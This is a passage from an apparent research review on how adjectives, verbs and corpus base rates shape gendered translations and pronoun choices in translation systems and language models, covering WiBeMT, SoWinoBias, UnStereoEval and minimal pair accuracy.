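That result is a problem for tests that measure stereotypes with single sentences. The choices of four of the five models correlated significantly with human ratings of how feminine each role is when there was no preceding sentence. When there was one, the correlation remained significant only in Llama 3.1, and only after a masculine pronoun. A test of "the bubbly mechanic" could therefore give a different result in a conversation about a woman, even if she is the customer rather than the mechanic.

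### Why any adjective might help

Together, these studies show that adding text does not have a fixed effect on gender. Explaining the WiBeMT result therefore requires something more specific about placing an adjective beside an occupation.

Masculine adjectives multiplied the odds that Google would translate a "she" sentence as feminine by about 1.5, but they did not push "he" sentences towards the feminine. This counts against the idea that systems associate description itself with women, which they might learn if writers describe women more often than men. Troles and Schmid worry that it could be discriminatory in itself if describing a person makes a feminine translation more likely. But a general push towards the feminine should affect men too. The same push would have lowered Google's accuracy on "he" sentences from 88.9 to about 84 percent, but with masculine adjectives it was 89.3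 percent. DeepL's would have fallen from 93.7 to 91 percent, but it was 93.3 percent. Unusable translations can't explain the discrepancy for DeepL, because it had few of them.

The masculine adjectives thus seem to have helped the systems follow the pronoun more than they pushed them toward feminine translations. The gain would appear mainly in the "she" sentences because the systems default to masculine forms and so already get most of the "he" sentences right. If this is correct, feminine translations can increase because a system follows the pronoun better rather than because it stereotypes more, and we can't tell which from the share of feminine translations alone.

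An adjective could have this effect by making its noun stand out. Stanovsky and colleagues always put the adjective before the person the pronoun refers to. So does the WiBeMT example that Hackenbuchner and colleagues quote, in which a sassy cook prepares a dish for a teacher "because she just learned a new dish", and "she" is the cook. This placement may help a system link the pronoun to the right person, whatever the adjective means. If so, "The cook prepared a dish for the sassy teacher", where the adjective describes the other person, should produce more errors about the cook's gender than the same sentence without an adjective.

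The adjective might also interrupt a habitual translation. A system trained on thousands of examples of "the developer" translated as "der Entwickler" may reproduce the phrase largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. "The affable developer" is rarer, so the pronoun may have more influence on the translation. If so, an unusual combination should help more than a common one such as "the good doctor", and an adjective describing one person should do little to help the system translate the other. None of the three experiments included these comparisons, so both explanations remain guesses, though they fit the counts.

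Feminine adjectives improved translations of the "she" sentences more than masculine adjectives did, and with DeepL they also caused more errors in sentences about men. The general effect of adding an adjective doesn't fully explain this difference, which probably also comes from the association of feminine adjectives with women.

### Newer systems

Translation systems still make gender errors on sentences without added adjectives, as two recent studies show. In 2025, Kappl tested five widely used translation systems and GPT-4o-mini on German sentences. Most showed gender bias, even though German marks the person's gender on the occupation noun, so the systems didn't have to infer it from a distant pronoun. In 2026, Manna and colleagues found that newer language models were not generally more accurate on WinoMT than older systems built only for translation. One of the newer models, TowerBase,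 a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation, did worse than Llama 2 on anti-stereotypical sentences.

GENDEROUS is the closest recent repetition of the adjective experiments. Hackenbuchner and colleagues collected translations from DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM in February and March 2025, with controls that the earlier work lacked. Each of 30 occupations appears in a short sentence such as "The assistant finished the work", once without an adjective and once with each of 15 adjectives (five feminine, five masculine and five neutral). People who knew the target languages well, rather than a program, judged the gender of every translation. But the sentences contain no gendered pronoun, so a feminine or masculine translation is never wrong.

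For men's and neutral occupations, around nine in ten translations into Greek, German and Spanish were masculine whatever the adjective. Adjectives made more difference for women's occupations. In Spanish, 54 percent of their translations were feminine with feminine adjectives, 42 percent with neutral ones and 32 percent with masculine ones. This 22-point gap is much wider than any in WiBeMT, which is plausible because no pronoun conflicted with the adjective and because the systems' gender choices are less consistent for women's occupations. Translation errors account for part of the gap. The masculine adjective "stable" was often translated as the noun for a place where horses are kept, and such translations counted as neither feminine nor masculine.

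Adding an adjective had no general effect on the gender of the translation. In a statistical model of the women's occupations, seven of the 15 adjectives raised the odds of a masculine translation compared with no adjective, and eight lowered them. Only "pleasant", "shy" and "stable" had a statistically significant effect. WiBeMT found that adjectives generally increased feminine translations when the sentence contained a pronoun. There was no such increase in these sentences, which had no pronoun. This fits the idea that adjectives help systems use the pronoun, although the two studies also differ in their systems, adjectives and occupations.

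*Gender bias in MT from Basque into Spanish* (Ceberio, Elejalde and colleagues, 2026) studies stereotypical adjectives together with occupations in translation from Basque, whose pronouns do not distinguish women from men. No one seems to have repeated the full WiBeMT design yet on systems from 2025 or 2026, with "she" and "he" in the sentences and neutral adjectives as a control.

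## Verbs and descriptions in sentences that state no gender

The sentence "The mechanic dances in the club" doesn't state the mechanic's gender, so a German translator may write "der Mechaniker" or "die Mechanikerin". Both are correct, so a tester can only check whether the verb changed the choice. In WiBeMT's verb sentences, the verb had a small effect even though no pronoun competed with it, because the systems wrote the masculine form almost every time.

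### Forty-two verbs and 99 occupations

Troles and Schmid used one sentence for each of their 42 verbs, such as "The X dances in the club" for a feminine verb and "The X boasts about the new car" for a masculine one. They replaced X with each of 99 occupations, which gave 2,079 sentences with feminine verbs and the same number with masculine verbs. The table shows the feminine share of the German translations, with the number of feminine translations in brackets.

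| English to German, July 2020 | Feminine verbs | Masculine verbs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 11.9% (242) | 6.6% (135) | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 7.5% (149) | 5.2% (104) | 2.3 |
| Google | 6.0% (120) | 5.4% (109) | 0.6 |

The difference was statistically significant for DeepL and Microsoft but not for Google. All six shares are far below those for the WiBeMT sentences with adjectives, in which pronouns identified half of the people as women.

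The occupation mattered much more than the verb. Troles and Schmid divided the occupations into three groups of 33 by gender score. In the most feminine group, the feminine share was 25.1 percent for DeepL, 19.0 percent for Microsoft and 17.6 percent for Google. In the other two groups it was below 2 percent for all three systems.

These group figures combine both kinds of verb, but they still show roughly where the verbs had their effect. DeepL produced 107 more feminine translations with feminine verbs than with masculine ones. Outside the feminine occupations it produced at most 55 feminine translations altogether, so at least about half of the difference must come from them. The true proportion is probably higher, because around nine in ten of DeepL's feminine translations were of feminine occupations. If that was true for each kind of verb, the feminine share within this group was about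 31 percent with feminine verbs and 18 percent with masculine ones, a difference of some 14 points, compared with only 5 overall.

The design leaves some doubt about whether the verbs caused the difference. Each verb has its own sentence, so "boasts" always appears with a new car and "dances" with a club, and either noun may have a gender association. The test includes no neutral verbs, so we can't tell which of the two lists shifted the translations. The significance tests also treat the 99 sentences that share a verb as independent. If their results have a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 2, which would halve Microsoft's chi-squared statistic from 8.4 to 4.2, just above the usual cutoff of 3.84. Halving DeepL's statistic of 33.7 would still leave it well above the cutoff.

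### How a masculine default hides a cue

A system that must write either "der Mechaniker" or "die Mechanikerin" turns a probability into a choice between two forms. Suppose it always writes the more probable form, and a certain verb triples the odds of the feminine form for every occupation.

| Chance of the feminine without the verb | With the verb | Form written without the verb | With the verb |
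|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | masculine | masculine |
| 20% | 43% | masculine | masculine |
| 40% | 67% | masculine | feminine |
| 90% | 96% | feminine | feminine |

The verb is equally strong in every row but changes the translation in only one. A cue that multiplies the odds by k changes the output only if the starting chance lies between 1/(1 + k) and one half. For k = 3, the range is 25 to 50 percent. A masculine default lowers the starting chance for every occupation, so few occupations fall within this range and most of those are associated with women, which is the pattern in the WiBeMT results.

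Troles and Schmid attribute the masculine default to German writers' use of the masculine for people in general, which the systems probably saw often in training, and to the lack of a pronoun in the verb sentences to indicate a woman. They suspect that Google Translate showed almost no difference between the verbs because it had the strongest masculine tendency of the three systems. It may therefore have associated "sew" with women as strongly as DeepL did.

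The same reasoning weakens a conclusion in the ConGA guidelines. Rescigno and colleagues found that the systems used masculine forms for many people whose gender was ambiguous, and inferred that the systems make too little use of cues in the English context. The translations alone can't establish this, because a cue may have raised the probability of the feminine form without making it more likely than the masculine one.

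Systems with the same default can also differ in how strongly their gender choices reflect an association. All fifteen systems in the Basque study preferred masculine forms. Murillo and colleagues did not vary the verbs, but they did correlate each system's share of feminine forms for an occupation with the share of women in that job. For translation into Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 (not significant) for the smallest Llama model.

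### Translating from languages with one pronoun for "he" and "she"

In translation from languages with one pronoun for women and men, how often a system writes "she" depends heavily on the source language. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) reports that Google Translate used "she" for 34 percent of occupation sentences from Finnish and Hungarian but only 3 percent of those from Turkish. It used "he" for 57 percent of the sentences from Finnish, 58 percent from Hungarian and 63 percent from Turkish. The remaining translations had a neutral pronoun or none that the study's program could identify. A verb associated with women would therefore have been less likely to change the pronoun in a translation from Turkish.

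Single examples of verbs as gender cues are easy to find, such as the Hungarian sentences about sewing and researching that Vanmassenhove lists. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) gives a Turkish example in which a person of unstated gender becomes "she", probably because the sentence is about child care. Such examples are weak evidence on their own, because Farkas and Németh found that capitalizing the first letter of a Hungarian sentence or dropping its indefinite article could also change the English pronoun.

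A test needs to combine the same verbs with many occupations. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, did this on a small scale in Bengali. Each prompt described someone who wakes up, does something and goes to work, then gave the person's occupation in a second sentence. They combined eight actions with eight occupations to make 64 prompts, and entered these into ChatGPT in new sessions on ten days.

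When the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT wrote "she" for all eight occupations, including doctor and engineer. With the other actions, such as eating breakfast, brushing teeth and praying, the pronoun depended on the occupation. ChatGPT wrote "he" for doctors, engineers, scientists and chefs, and "she" for nurses, nutritionists and assistants. In separate prompts that gave only an occupation, it wrote "he" for the doctor every time. Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the action's gender association seems to override the occupation's.

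This effect is much stronger than in WiBeMT, where nearly all doctors and engineers stayed masculine even with feminine verbs. Part of the difference may come from the order of the sentences. The action is always in the same sentence as the first pronoun, while the occupation comes in the next one. After writing "She wakes up", ChatGPT would have to use "she" again for the same person. Putting the occupation first would test this explanation.

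The "she" for reading is also hard to explain as a stereotype. Ghosh and Caliskan cite earlier work in which translation tools associated reading with men, and Google Translate used "he" for the person reading in the Hungarian sentence. Each action was tested in only one wording (except prayer, which had two), so something else in the Bengali phrase may have led to the "she". Repeating the prompts on ten days showed that ChatGPT's answer was stable, but it did not test any new phrases.

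Descriptions with no clear gender association can strengthen the default. In Farkas and Németh's test of "good" and "bad" with 742 Hungarian occupations, every description made "she" less common.

| Hungarian to English, April 2020 | Share of "she" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| occupation alone | 21% | baseline |
| "good" | 16% | −5 |
| "very good" | 14% | −7 |
| "bad" | 10% | −11 |
| "very bad" | 9% | −12 |

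Nearly every change was from "she" to "he". Adjectives had the opposite effect in WiBeMT, where the English sentences had a pronoun that the systems could follow. Farkas and Németh suggest that more complex sentences make "he" more likely, but length alone doesn't explain the results in the table. "Bad" is as short as "good" but removed about twice as many feminine pronouns.

*Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) found a similar division in commercial translation systems for Turkish and English. The systems defaulted to male when the adjective carried no stereotype, but stereotypes in the context regularly affected the result. Tests of these systems therefore also need a neutral adjective for comparison.

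In some sentences the pronoun is neutral but the meaning still determines who it refers to. In one Indonesian item from *Translate With Care*, Isabella likes sports, Ali likes music, and "dia" (he or she) wants to be a professional athlete. The sensible translation is "she", but a system that follows stereotypes about athletes would write "he". GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89 percent of such items and Google Translate in 55 percent.

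GPT-4's accuracy on the whole set was only 36 percent. In 60 percent of the items, the meaning leaves open which person is meant, and only a neutral word such as "one" counts as correct. The overall score implies that GPT-4 was right on only about 1 percent of these. It nearly always picked a gender, and in sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate picked "he" four to six times as often as "she". So a system that uses meaning when it settles the answer can still follow associations when it doesn't. These items name a woman and a man, though, so they contain words that point to gender, which Dawkins also removed.

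### An adjective and an occupation linked through gender

Dawkins's test set, SoWinoBias, consists of sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". A coreference system has to decide whether "they" refers to the doctor or the nurse. The sentence has no explicit gender word, and Dawkins uses "they" to refer to a person of any gender.

In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, because people usually like someone for a quality that person has. This inference depends on the verb. In "The nurse dazzled the doctor because they were beautiful", "they" is again the nurse, who is now mentioned first. Dawkins uses only "liked" with positive adjectives and "disliked" with negative ones, so "they" always refers to the second person mentioned. If the occupations are swapped to give "The nurse liked the doctor because they were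 beautiful", "they" refers to the doctor.

All the adjectives are associated with women. A sentence counts as stereotypical if the adjective describes someone in an occupation associated with women, such as nursing, and anti-stereotypical if the occupation is associated with men. The test set has 4,096 sentences of each kind, built from 16 occupations associated with women and 16 associated with men.

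"Beautiful" and "nurse" have little to do with each other in meaning, but both occur in text about women. In word embeddings this can make their vectors similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a measure of how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender:

β(w, v) = [ w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖) ] ÷ (w·v)

Here w and v are word vectors of length 1, so w·v is their cosine similarity. The vectors w⊥ and v⊥ are w and v minus their components along a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Dividing by their lengths, ‖w⊥‖ and ‖v⊥‖, makes the second term a cosine similarity too.

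Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.30 and their components along the gender direction are 0.4 and 0.5. The gender part contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which leaves 0.10. Dividing this by the lengths of the vectors without their gender components, 0.92 and 0.87, gives a similarity of about 0.13. The measure β is (0.30 − 0.13) ÷ 0.30, or about 0.58, so gender accounts for more than half of the similarity. A coreference system that links words with similar vectors could connect "beautiful" to the nurse solely because of this gender similarity.

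Dawkins tested a 2018 coreference system that combines GloVe embeddings with ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding sentence. It was right on 64.2 percent of the stereotypical sentences and 46.8 percent of the anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 17.4 points. The gap was 20.1 points for positive adjectives such as "lovely" and 14.6 for negative ones such as "hysterical".

The two percentages also show that the system made little use of the meaning. If every wrong answer was the other occupation, the system chose the person the meaning requires in 55.5 percent of the sentences, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and chose the occupation associated with women in 58.7 percent. The occupations' gender associations therefore influenced its answers more than the reason for liking or disliking someone did.

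The test can't show that the adjectives caused this preference, because a system that tended to link "they" to nurses and maids whatever the adjective would produce the same gap. Sentences with adjectives associated with men, such as "The nurse liked the doctor because they were brave", would separate the two explanations, but SoWinoBias has none. If the adjective matters, the system should favor the doctor more often in these sentences than in ones with "beautiful". SoWinoBias also lacks neutral adjectives, which would show how strongly the system prefers one occupation without a cue.

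### Trying to remove the link

Dawkins tried four methods of removing gender from the GloVe embeddings and left the ELMo embeddings unchanged. Hard Debias subtracts the gender direction from words that should be neutral. GN-GloVe trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one component, which the user then drops. RAN pushes apart neutral words that are close to each other because of gender. INLP repeatedly removes whatever a simple classifier could use to predict a word's gender.

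She also retrained each version of the system on gender-swapped data, in which "he" becomes "she", "mother" becomes "father" and so on. The table gives the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. A negative number means the system did better on the anti-stereotypical ones. The table includes WinoBias, where the sentences contain "he" or "she".

| Embedding | SoWinoBias gap | With swapped data | WinoBias gap | With swapped data |
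|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, unchanged | 17.4 | 6.4 | 29.0 | 8.0 |
| Hard Debias | 14.3 | 27.0 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| GN-GloVe | 18.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −7.0 |
| RAN | 10.2 | 10.0 | 19.6 | −3.7 |
| INLP | 22.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

*The SoWinoBias gaps are in accuracy and the WinoBias gaps in F1.*

Of the methods for debiasing embeddings, only RAN substantially reduced the SoWinoBias gap on its own. INLP widened it, although both methods target indirect links of this kind. Gender-swapped training data helped more, cutting the gap from 17.4 to 6.4 points with unchanged embeddings and to 2.4 points with GN-GloVe.

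Hard Debias with swapped data had the smallest gap on WinoBias and the largest on SoWinoBias. A developer who tested only sentences with "he" and "she" would therefore have chosen the system with the largest gap on sentences without them. Adding swapped data to Hard Debias widened the SoWinoBias gap to 27.0 points because accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.1 percent on the stereotypical sentences but only from 49.2 to 50.1 percent on the others. Dawkins does not explain why the stereotypical sentences improved more. She reports a single result for each combination, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

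### Recommendation letters without names or pronouns

Real texts contain many weak cues at once. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology training program in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*. They replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and changed masculine words such as "he", "Mr." and "father" to their feminine counterparts, so that the letters referred to every applicant as "she". They then trained three language models to predict each applicant's gender from the edited letters.

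DistilBERT, the smallest of the models, was right 99.9 percent of the time when the letters kept their original pronouns and titles. Without those words, its accuracy was 63.3 percent, and RoBERTa and Llama 2 reached about 61 percent. Answering "male" every time would have been more accurate, because 69 percent of the letters were for men, although Alexander and colleagues describe the models' results as well above chance.

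The models did detect a weak gender signal in the wording. DistilBERT labeled 40 percent of the letters about women as female, but also 26 percent of the letters about men, so a letter about a woman was about 1.5 times as likely to get that label. The label raises the chance that the applicant is a woman from 31 to 41 percent, so even a letter labeled female was more likely to be about a man. These models were also trained for exactly this task, so their results don't show that a translation system would use the signal.

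Words that pointed towards women included "delightful", "wonderful", "humanitarian" and "children", and words that pointed towards men included "humble", "respectful", "military" and "combat". Some of these words reflect how the letter writers described applicants, while others probably reflect what the applicants had done. When the researchers masked "leadership" in a selection of letters, DistilBERT's prediction changed from male to female nine times and from female to male three times.

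They also masked the most telling nouns, verbs and adjectives throughout the letters and retrained the models. DistilBERT's average F1 for the two genders fell only from 0.577 to 0.55. Llama 2's fell further, from 0.561 to 0.408, probably because it had stopped distinguishing between the letters at all. Its accuracy was now 69.0 percent, and its average recall, the share of each gender's letters that it identified, was exactly one half. A model that answers "male" for every letter gets all three of these scores.

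Alexander and colleagues warn that masking can also harm applicants by hiding their good qualities and relevant experience along with their gender. If "military" and "combat" are masked, an admissions committee might not learn that an applicant had served in a war.

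## What remains when the gendered words are removed

If statistical cues alone determined whether a model prefers "he" or "she", it should have no preference in a sentence without them. Belem and colleagues tested this with UnStereoEval, a method for producing English sentences in which no word is strongly associated with women or men. All 28 language models they tested still preferred one pronoun in most of these sentences. Some of this preference may reflect that "he" is more common than "she" in most corpora, but that can't explain why several models preferred "she".

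### How UnStereoEval filters and scores sentences

UnStereoEval starts from the gender score δ, which compares how often a word occurs near "she" and near "he" in the Pile. A sentence's score is the δ of its most strongly gendered word:

MaxPMI(s) = the δ(w) with the largest absolute value among the words w in s

If the words in a sentence score 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7, the sentence scores 0.7. The filter keeps a sentence only if its score is within a chosen distance of zero. Belem and colleagues used thresholds of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5, so this sentence would pass at 0.8 and fail at 0.65 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.65 allows a word to be up to 1.9 times as frequent near one pronoun as near the other, after adjusting for how common each pronoun is.

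At that threshold, only 409 of 1,586 WinoBias sentences and 107 of 240 Winogender sentences remain. Both sets use occupations with gender associations, so the filter removes most of their sentences.

To get more sentences, the researchers picked 500 words with scores close to zero, such as "campsites" and "jinxed". For each word, they asked ChatGPT to write five sentences with "she" and five with "he", and to avoid stereotypes. They swapped the pronouns to make a second version of each sentence. They then asked ChatGPT whether each version was likely, and dropped the pair if either was not. This removed sentences such as "Brad is known for his creativity", which the word filter would have let through. They repeated the process with limits of 5, 10 and 20 words, which produced three sets of between 4,400 and 4,900 pairs, and then applied the word filter. Six computer scientists checked 100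 sentences from each set and on average considered 97 percent of them neutral.

The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two versions of the whole sentence. They counted the pair as biased if one version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. For example, if a model gives "We appreciate that he's here" a probability of 5 in a billion and the version with "she" 3 in a billion, the ratio is 1.67, so the pair counts as biased.

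### What the 28 models preferred

On the shortest generated sentences, the share of pairs without a preference ranged from 9 percent for MPT 30B to 41 percent for GPT-J. It ranged from 5 to 31 percent on the filtered WinoBias sentences and from 3 to 44 percent on those from Winogender. The table shows six of the models at a threshold of 0.65.

| Share of pairs (rounded) | Short generated sentences: "she" / "he" / neither | WinoBias: "she" / "he" / neither |
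|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 36% / 24% / 41% | 12% / 67% / 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 18% / 44% / 38% | 8% / 78% / 14% |
| OLMo 7B | 64% / 18% / 17% | 6% / 78% / 16% |
| MPT 30B | 73% / 18% / 9% | 6% / 80% / 14% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 10% / 71% / 18% | 10% / 72% / 19% |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed from training data | 72% / 15% / 13% | 4% / 81% / 15% |

All 28 models favored "he" on the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences. On the short generated sentences, 11 of them favored "she".

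Tightening the filter made little difference. Going from no filter to a threshold of 0.65 changed the share of pairs without a preference by at most about 1 percentage point on the short generated sentences, 7 on WinoBias and 12 on Winogender. The result for the generated sentences is weak evidence because they already contained few gendered words, and 84 percent of them passed the filter. The WinoBias result is more informative because the filter removed three quarters of the sentences.

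Larger models were not consistently more neutral. On the short generated sentences, the three Llama 2 models had no preference in 23, 19 and 38 percent of pairs, from smallest to largest. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) did find a trend with size when models chose pronouns for Winogender sentences. All the models favored "he", but among those that write from left to right, the preference weakened steadily as size increased from 17 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The two results may be compatible, because the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, also had the strongest preference for "he" in their family on the filtered WinoBias sentences, and there was no clear trend among the larger ones.

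The newest models tested in UnStereoEval date from early 2024. No one seems to have repeated the full test on later models, though some newer studies cover parts of the same question.

### When "he" is more common in the corpus

Belem and colleagues expected roughly equal probabilities because they had removed the gender correlations that a model could have learned in training. But δ corrects for how common "she" and "he" are overall, and predicting the next word doesn't require this correction.

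Suppose again that "she" occurs in 1,000,000 windows of text and "he" in 2,000,000. A word with a δ of zero appears in the same share of each, say 0.01 percent, which is 100 windows with "she" and 200 with "he". In general:

windows with "she" ÷ windows with "he" = (total for "she" ÷ total for "he") × e^δ

When δ is zero, e^δ is 1, so only the ratio of the totals is left. A model that reproduced this corpus perfectly would make "he" twice as probable as "she". Because 2 is more than 1.65, the test would count the model as biased.

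That model would give the two pronouns equal probability only for a word that appears in as many windows with "she" as with "he". Such a word has a δ of ln 2, or 0.69, so the filter would remove it at a threshold of 0.65.

In real corpora the ratio is often at least this large. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, counted 161.9 million documents in the Pile that contain a form of "he" and 68.0 million that contain a form of "she", a ratio of 2.4 to 1. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the ratio was 1.6 to 1, so a model that matched C4 would narrowly pass the test. These are counts of documents, and the ratio of individual pronouns may differ. *ROBBIE* (2023) found more "he" than "she" in most of the public datasets it examined. *BeanCounter* (2024) describes a corpus of business filings with a similar imbalance and suggests that training on such text could make a model default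 to "he" when no gender is stated.

The WinoBias results fit this explanation. Before filtering, the share of pairs in which a model preferred "he" was on average 55 points higher than the share in which it preferred "she". At a threshold of 0.65 the difference was 68 points, and it had grown in all 28 models. This is what one would expect if words such as "nurse" had been pulling some sentences towards "she", and removing them left the models' default. (On Winogender, where far fewer sentences remained, the difference grew in some models and shrank in others.)

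The 2.4 to 1 ratio in the Pile could explain much of the size of the preference, but probably not all of it. Belem and colleagues also measured how many pairs count as neutral as the limit of 1.65 is relaxed. For the median model on the filtered WinoBias sentences, those figures imply that the more probable version was on average at least four times as probable as the other.

Equal probability may still be the right goal for fairness, but a model that misses it has not necessarily added bias beyond what was in the corpus.

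*EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in many European languages, estimates how often a model chooses the masculine by default in each language and measures stereotypes as deviations from that rate. If a model chooses the masculine 60 percent of the time by default but 45 percent of the time in sentences about being neat, the 15-point drop means it associates neatness with women, even though 45 percent is close to an even split.

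### Why the base rate can't explain a preference for "she"

The Pile has 2.4 times as many documents for "he" as for "she", so a model that matched it should almost never prefer "she" on these sentences. A single word would need a δ of about 1.4, more than twice the limit of 0.65, for the test to record a preference for "she". Several weaker words could add up to that, but the typical short sentence has only six words, including words like "the".

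Yet MPT 30B preferred "she" in 73 percent of these pairs, often by a wide margin. The same calculation as for WinoBias gives an average ratio of at least 70 to 1 between the two versions, counting preferences in both directions. Neither the base rate nor the slight leanings that the filter allows can plausibly explain such a gap.

The two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters are even harder to explain. One was trained on the full Pile and the other on a version without duplicate documents. The first preferred "he" in 71 percent of the short generated pairs, and the second preferred "she" in 72 percent. Removing duplicates is unlikely to have reversed the balance of "he" and "she" in the corpus, so at most one of the models can be following that balance. On WinoBias, both preferred "he".

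The position of the pronoun may be part of the reason. It is the first word in the typical short generated sentence but comes after nine words in the typical WinoBias sentence. A model scoring "She" or "He" as the first word can rely only on how texts tend to begin, and small differences in training may affect these predictions more than those in the middle of a sentence. Many models also had weaker preferences when the sentences were longer. For Mixtral, the lead of "he" over "she" fell from 51 points with a five-word limit to 27 with a ten-word limit and 5 with a twenty-word limit. Putting the same neutral opening before every pronoun would test this explanation.

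*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) concludes that the direction of a model's gender preference depends largely on the individual training run. It tested 16 reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, on Winogender. Six leaned towards men, four towards women, and six towards neither. The paper also warns against relying on one test, since three of the six neutral models significantly preferred gender stereotypes on another.

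Some newer models may favor "she" because their developers tried to correct the opposite bias. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) raises this possibility after finding strong associations with "she" in Llama 4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. This explanation is less likely for Pythia and OLMo, because Belem and colleagues tested versions without the later training in which developers usually make such corrections.

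### What a limit on single words misses

A sentence can pass the filter even if its words together point clearly to one gender. If each word contributes its evidence independently, their δ scores add up:

ln(odds of "she" to "he") = ln(total for "she" ÷ total for "he") + δ₁ + δ₂ + …

A sentence containing four words with a δ of −0.4 passes at a threshold of 0.5, but together the words multiply the odds of "he" by e^1.6, or about 5. A sentence with one word at 0.9 and another at −0.9 fails at every threshold, although the two cancel out. Adding the scores is only an approximation because real words are not independent, but it shows why the strongest word can be a poor guide to the whole sentence. In the recommendation letters, for example, DistilBERT predicted the applicants' gender almost as well after Alexander and colleagues had masked the most telling words.

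The filter also can't classify the many words for which δ is undefined. These include any word that occurs only near "she" or only near "he", and such words may be the most one-sided.

Phrases can have gender associations that their individual words lack. "Hot" and "flash" are not gendered words, but a hot flash is usually a symptom of menopause. The topic of a sentence can matter too. Most models preferred "she" in "collapsed from exhaustion and stress" and "he" in a sentence about the crazy idea of starting a business, which fits familiar stereotypes. But they also preferred "he" for someone patiently guiding students and "she" for "the perfect spy". Belem and colleagues looked for hidden stereotypes and grouped similar sentences by computer, but found no obvious pattern.

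The wording may also contain associations from ChatGPT, which wrote half of the sentences about a woman and half about a man. If ChatGPT described women and men slightly differently, swapping the pronoun afterwards would not remove the difference. A tester could check this by comparing the results for the two halves.

A word can influence the choice of gender even when it doesn't describe the person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. When a sentence incidentally mentioned something associated with women, the models answered "female" 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for plain sentences such as "Someone was walking down the street". In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, these incidental mentions shifted the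 log odds of "she" versus "he" 81 percent as much as direct involvement, such as shopping at the store.

Chen and colleagues also tried 21 neutral items, such as a coffee shop. In all four models, "she" was slightly more likely after a sentence that mentioned one of these in passing than after the plain sentence. The researchers attribute the difference to imperfectly matched wording, so even a sentence about walking down the street may not be a neutral baseline.

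## Telling comprehension from reliance on associations

A system that correctly translates a sentence calling the bubbly mechanic "she" may have used the pronoun or relied on the adjective. Comparing its translations of related sentences can show which. For testing purposes, a system comprehends the stated gender if its answer changes when "she" becomes "he" and stays the same when "bubbly" becomes "grizzled". This definition covers only behavior and leaves open whether anything inside the system resembles human understanding.

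### Scoring sentences in pairs

Minimal pair accuracy (MPA) measures how a system responds to the pronoun. It is the share of he/she sentence pairs in which the system gets both genders right. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues introduced it for English-to-Italian translation in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025). They matched each stereotypical WinoMT sentence with the anti-stereotypical version that differs only in the pronoun, which gave 1,584 pairs. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the correct translation of "the librarian" is "la bibliotecaria", and with "he" it is "il bibliotecario". All three systems tested got this pair right, but none produced "la meccanica" for a mechanic referred to as "she".

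MPA distinguishes between systems that have the same accuracy. A system that always follows the stereotype, or always uses the masculine, gets exactly one sentence in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50 percent and its MPA is 0. A system that picks the masculine or feminine at random for each sentence also has an accuracy of 50 percent, but its MPA is 25 percent because it gets both sentences right in a quarter of the pairs.

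A system with an MPA below 25 percent is therefore not necessarily worse than a coin flip at using pronouns. A coin flip also reverses a quarter of the pairs, choosing a man for "she" and a woman for "he". A system with an MPA of 10 percent may hardly ever do that, and may instead give both sentences the same gender, as a default or a stereotype would. Testers should also report the share of reversed pairs, since a high share points to guessing.

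Manna and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to three language models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, its translation-trained version TowerBase, and TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase after instruction tuning (further training on translation tasks phrased as instructions). The table also includes the three systems from 2025, which have a separate component for reading the source text.

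| English to Italian | Accuracy, all of WinoMT | Accuracy, paired sentences | MPA | MPA, men's occupations | MPA, women's occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 45% | 6.1% | 2% | 10% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 61% | 30.2% | 19% | 42% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 65% | 38.5% | 29% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 52% | 13.1% | 7% | 19% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 51% | 12.3% | 6% | 19% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 63% | 36.7% | 36% | 37% |

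*The columns in whole percentages follow from the breakdowns in the two papers.*

Accuracy on all of WinoMT is slightly too low to compare with MPA because it includes the 240 sentences with "they", and the published breakdown implies that all of them were counted as errors. On the paired sentences alone, Llama 2 and TowerBase were right about half the time, the same as random guessing, but their MPA was only about half of what random guessing would produce.

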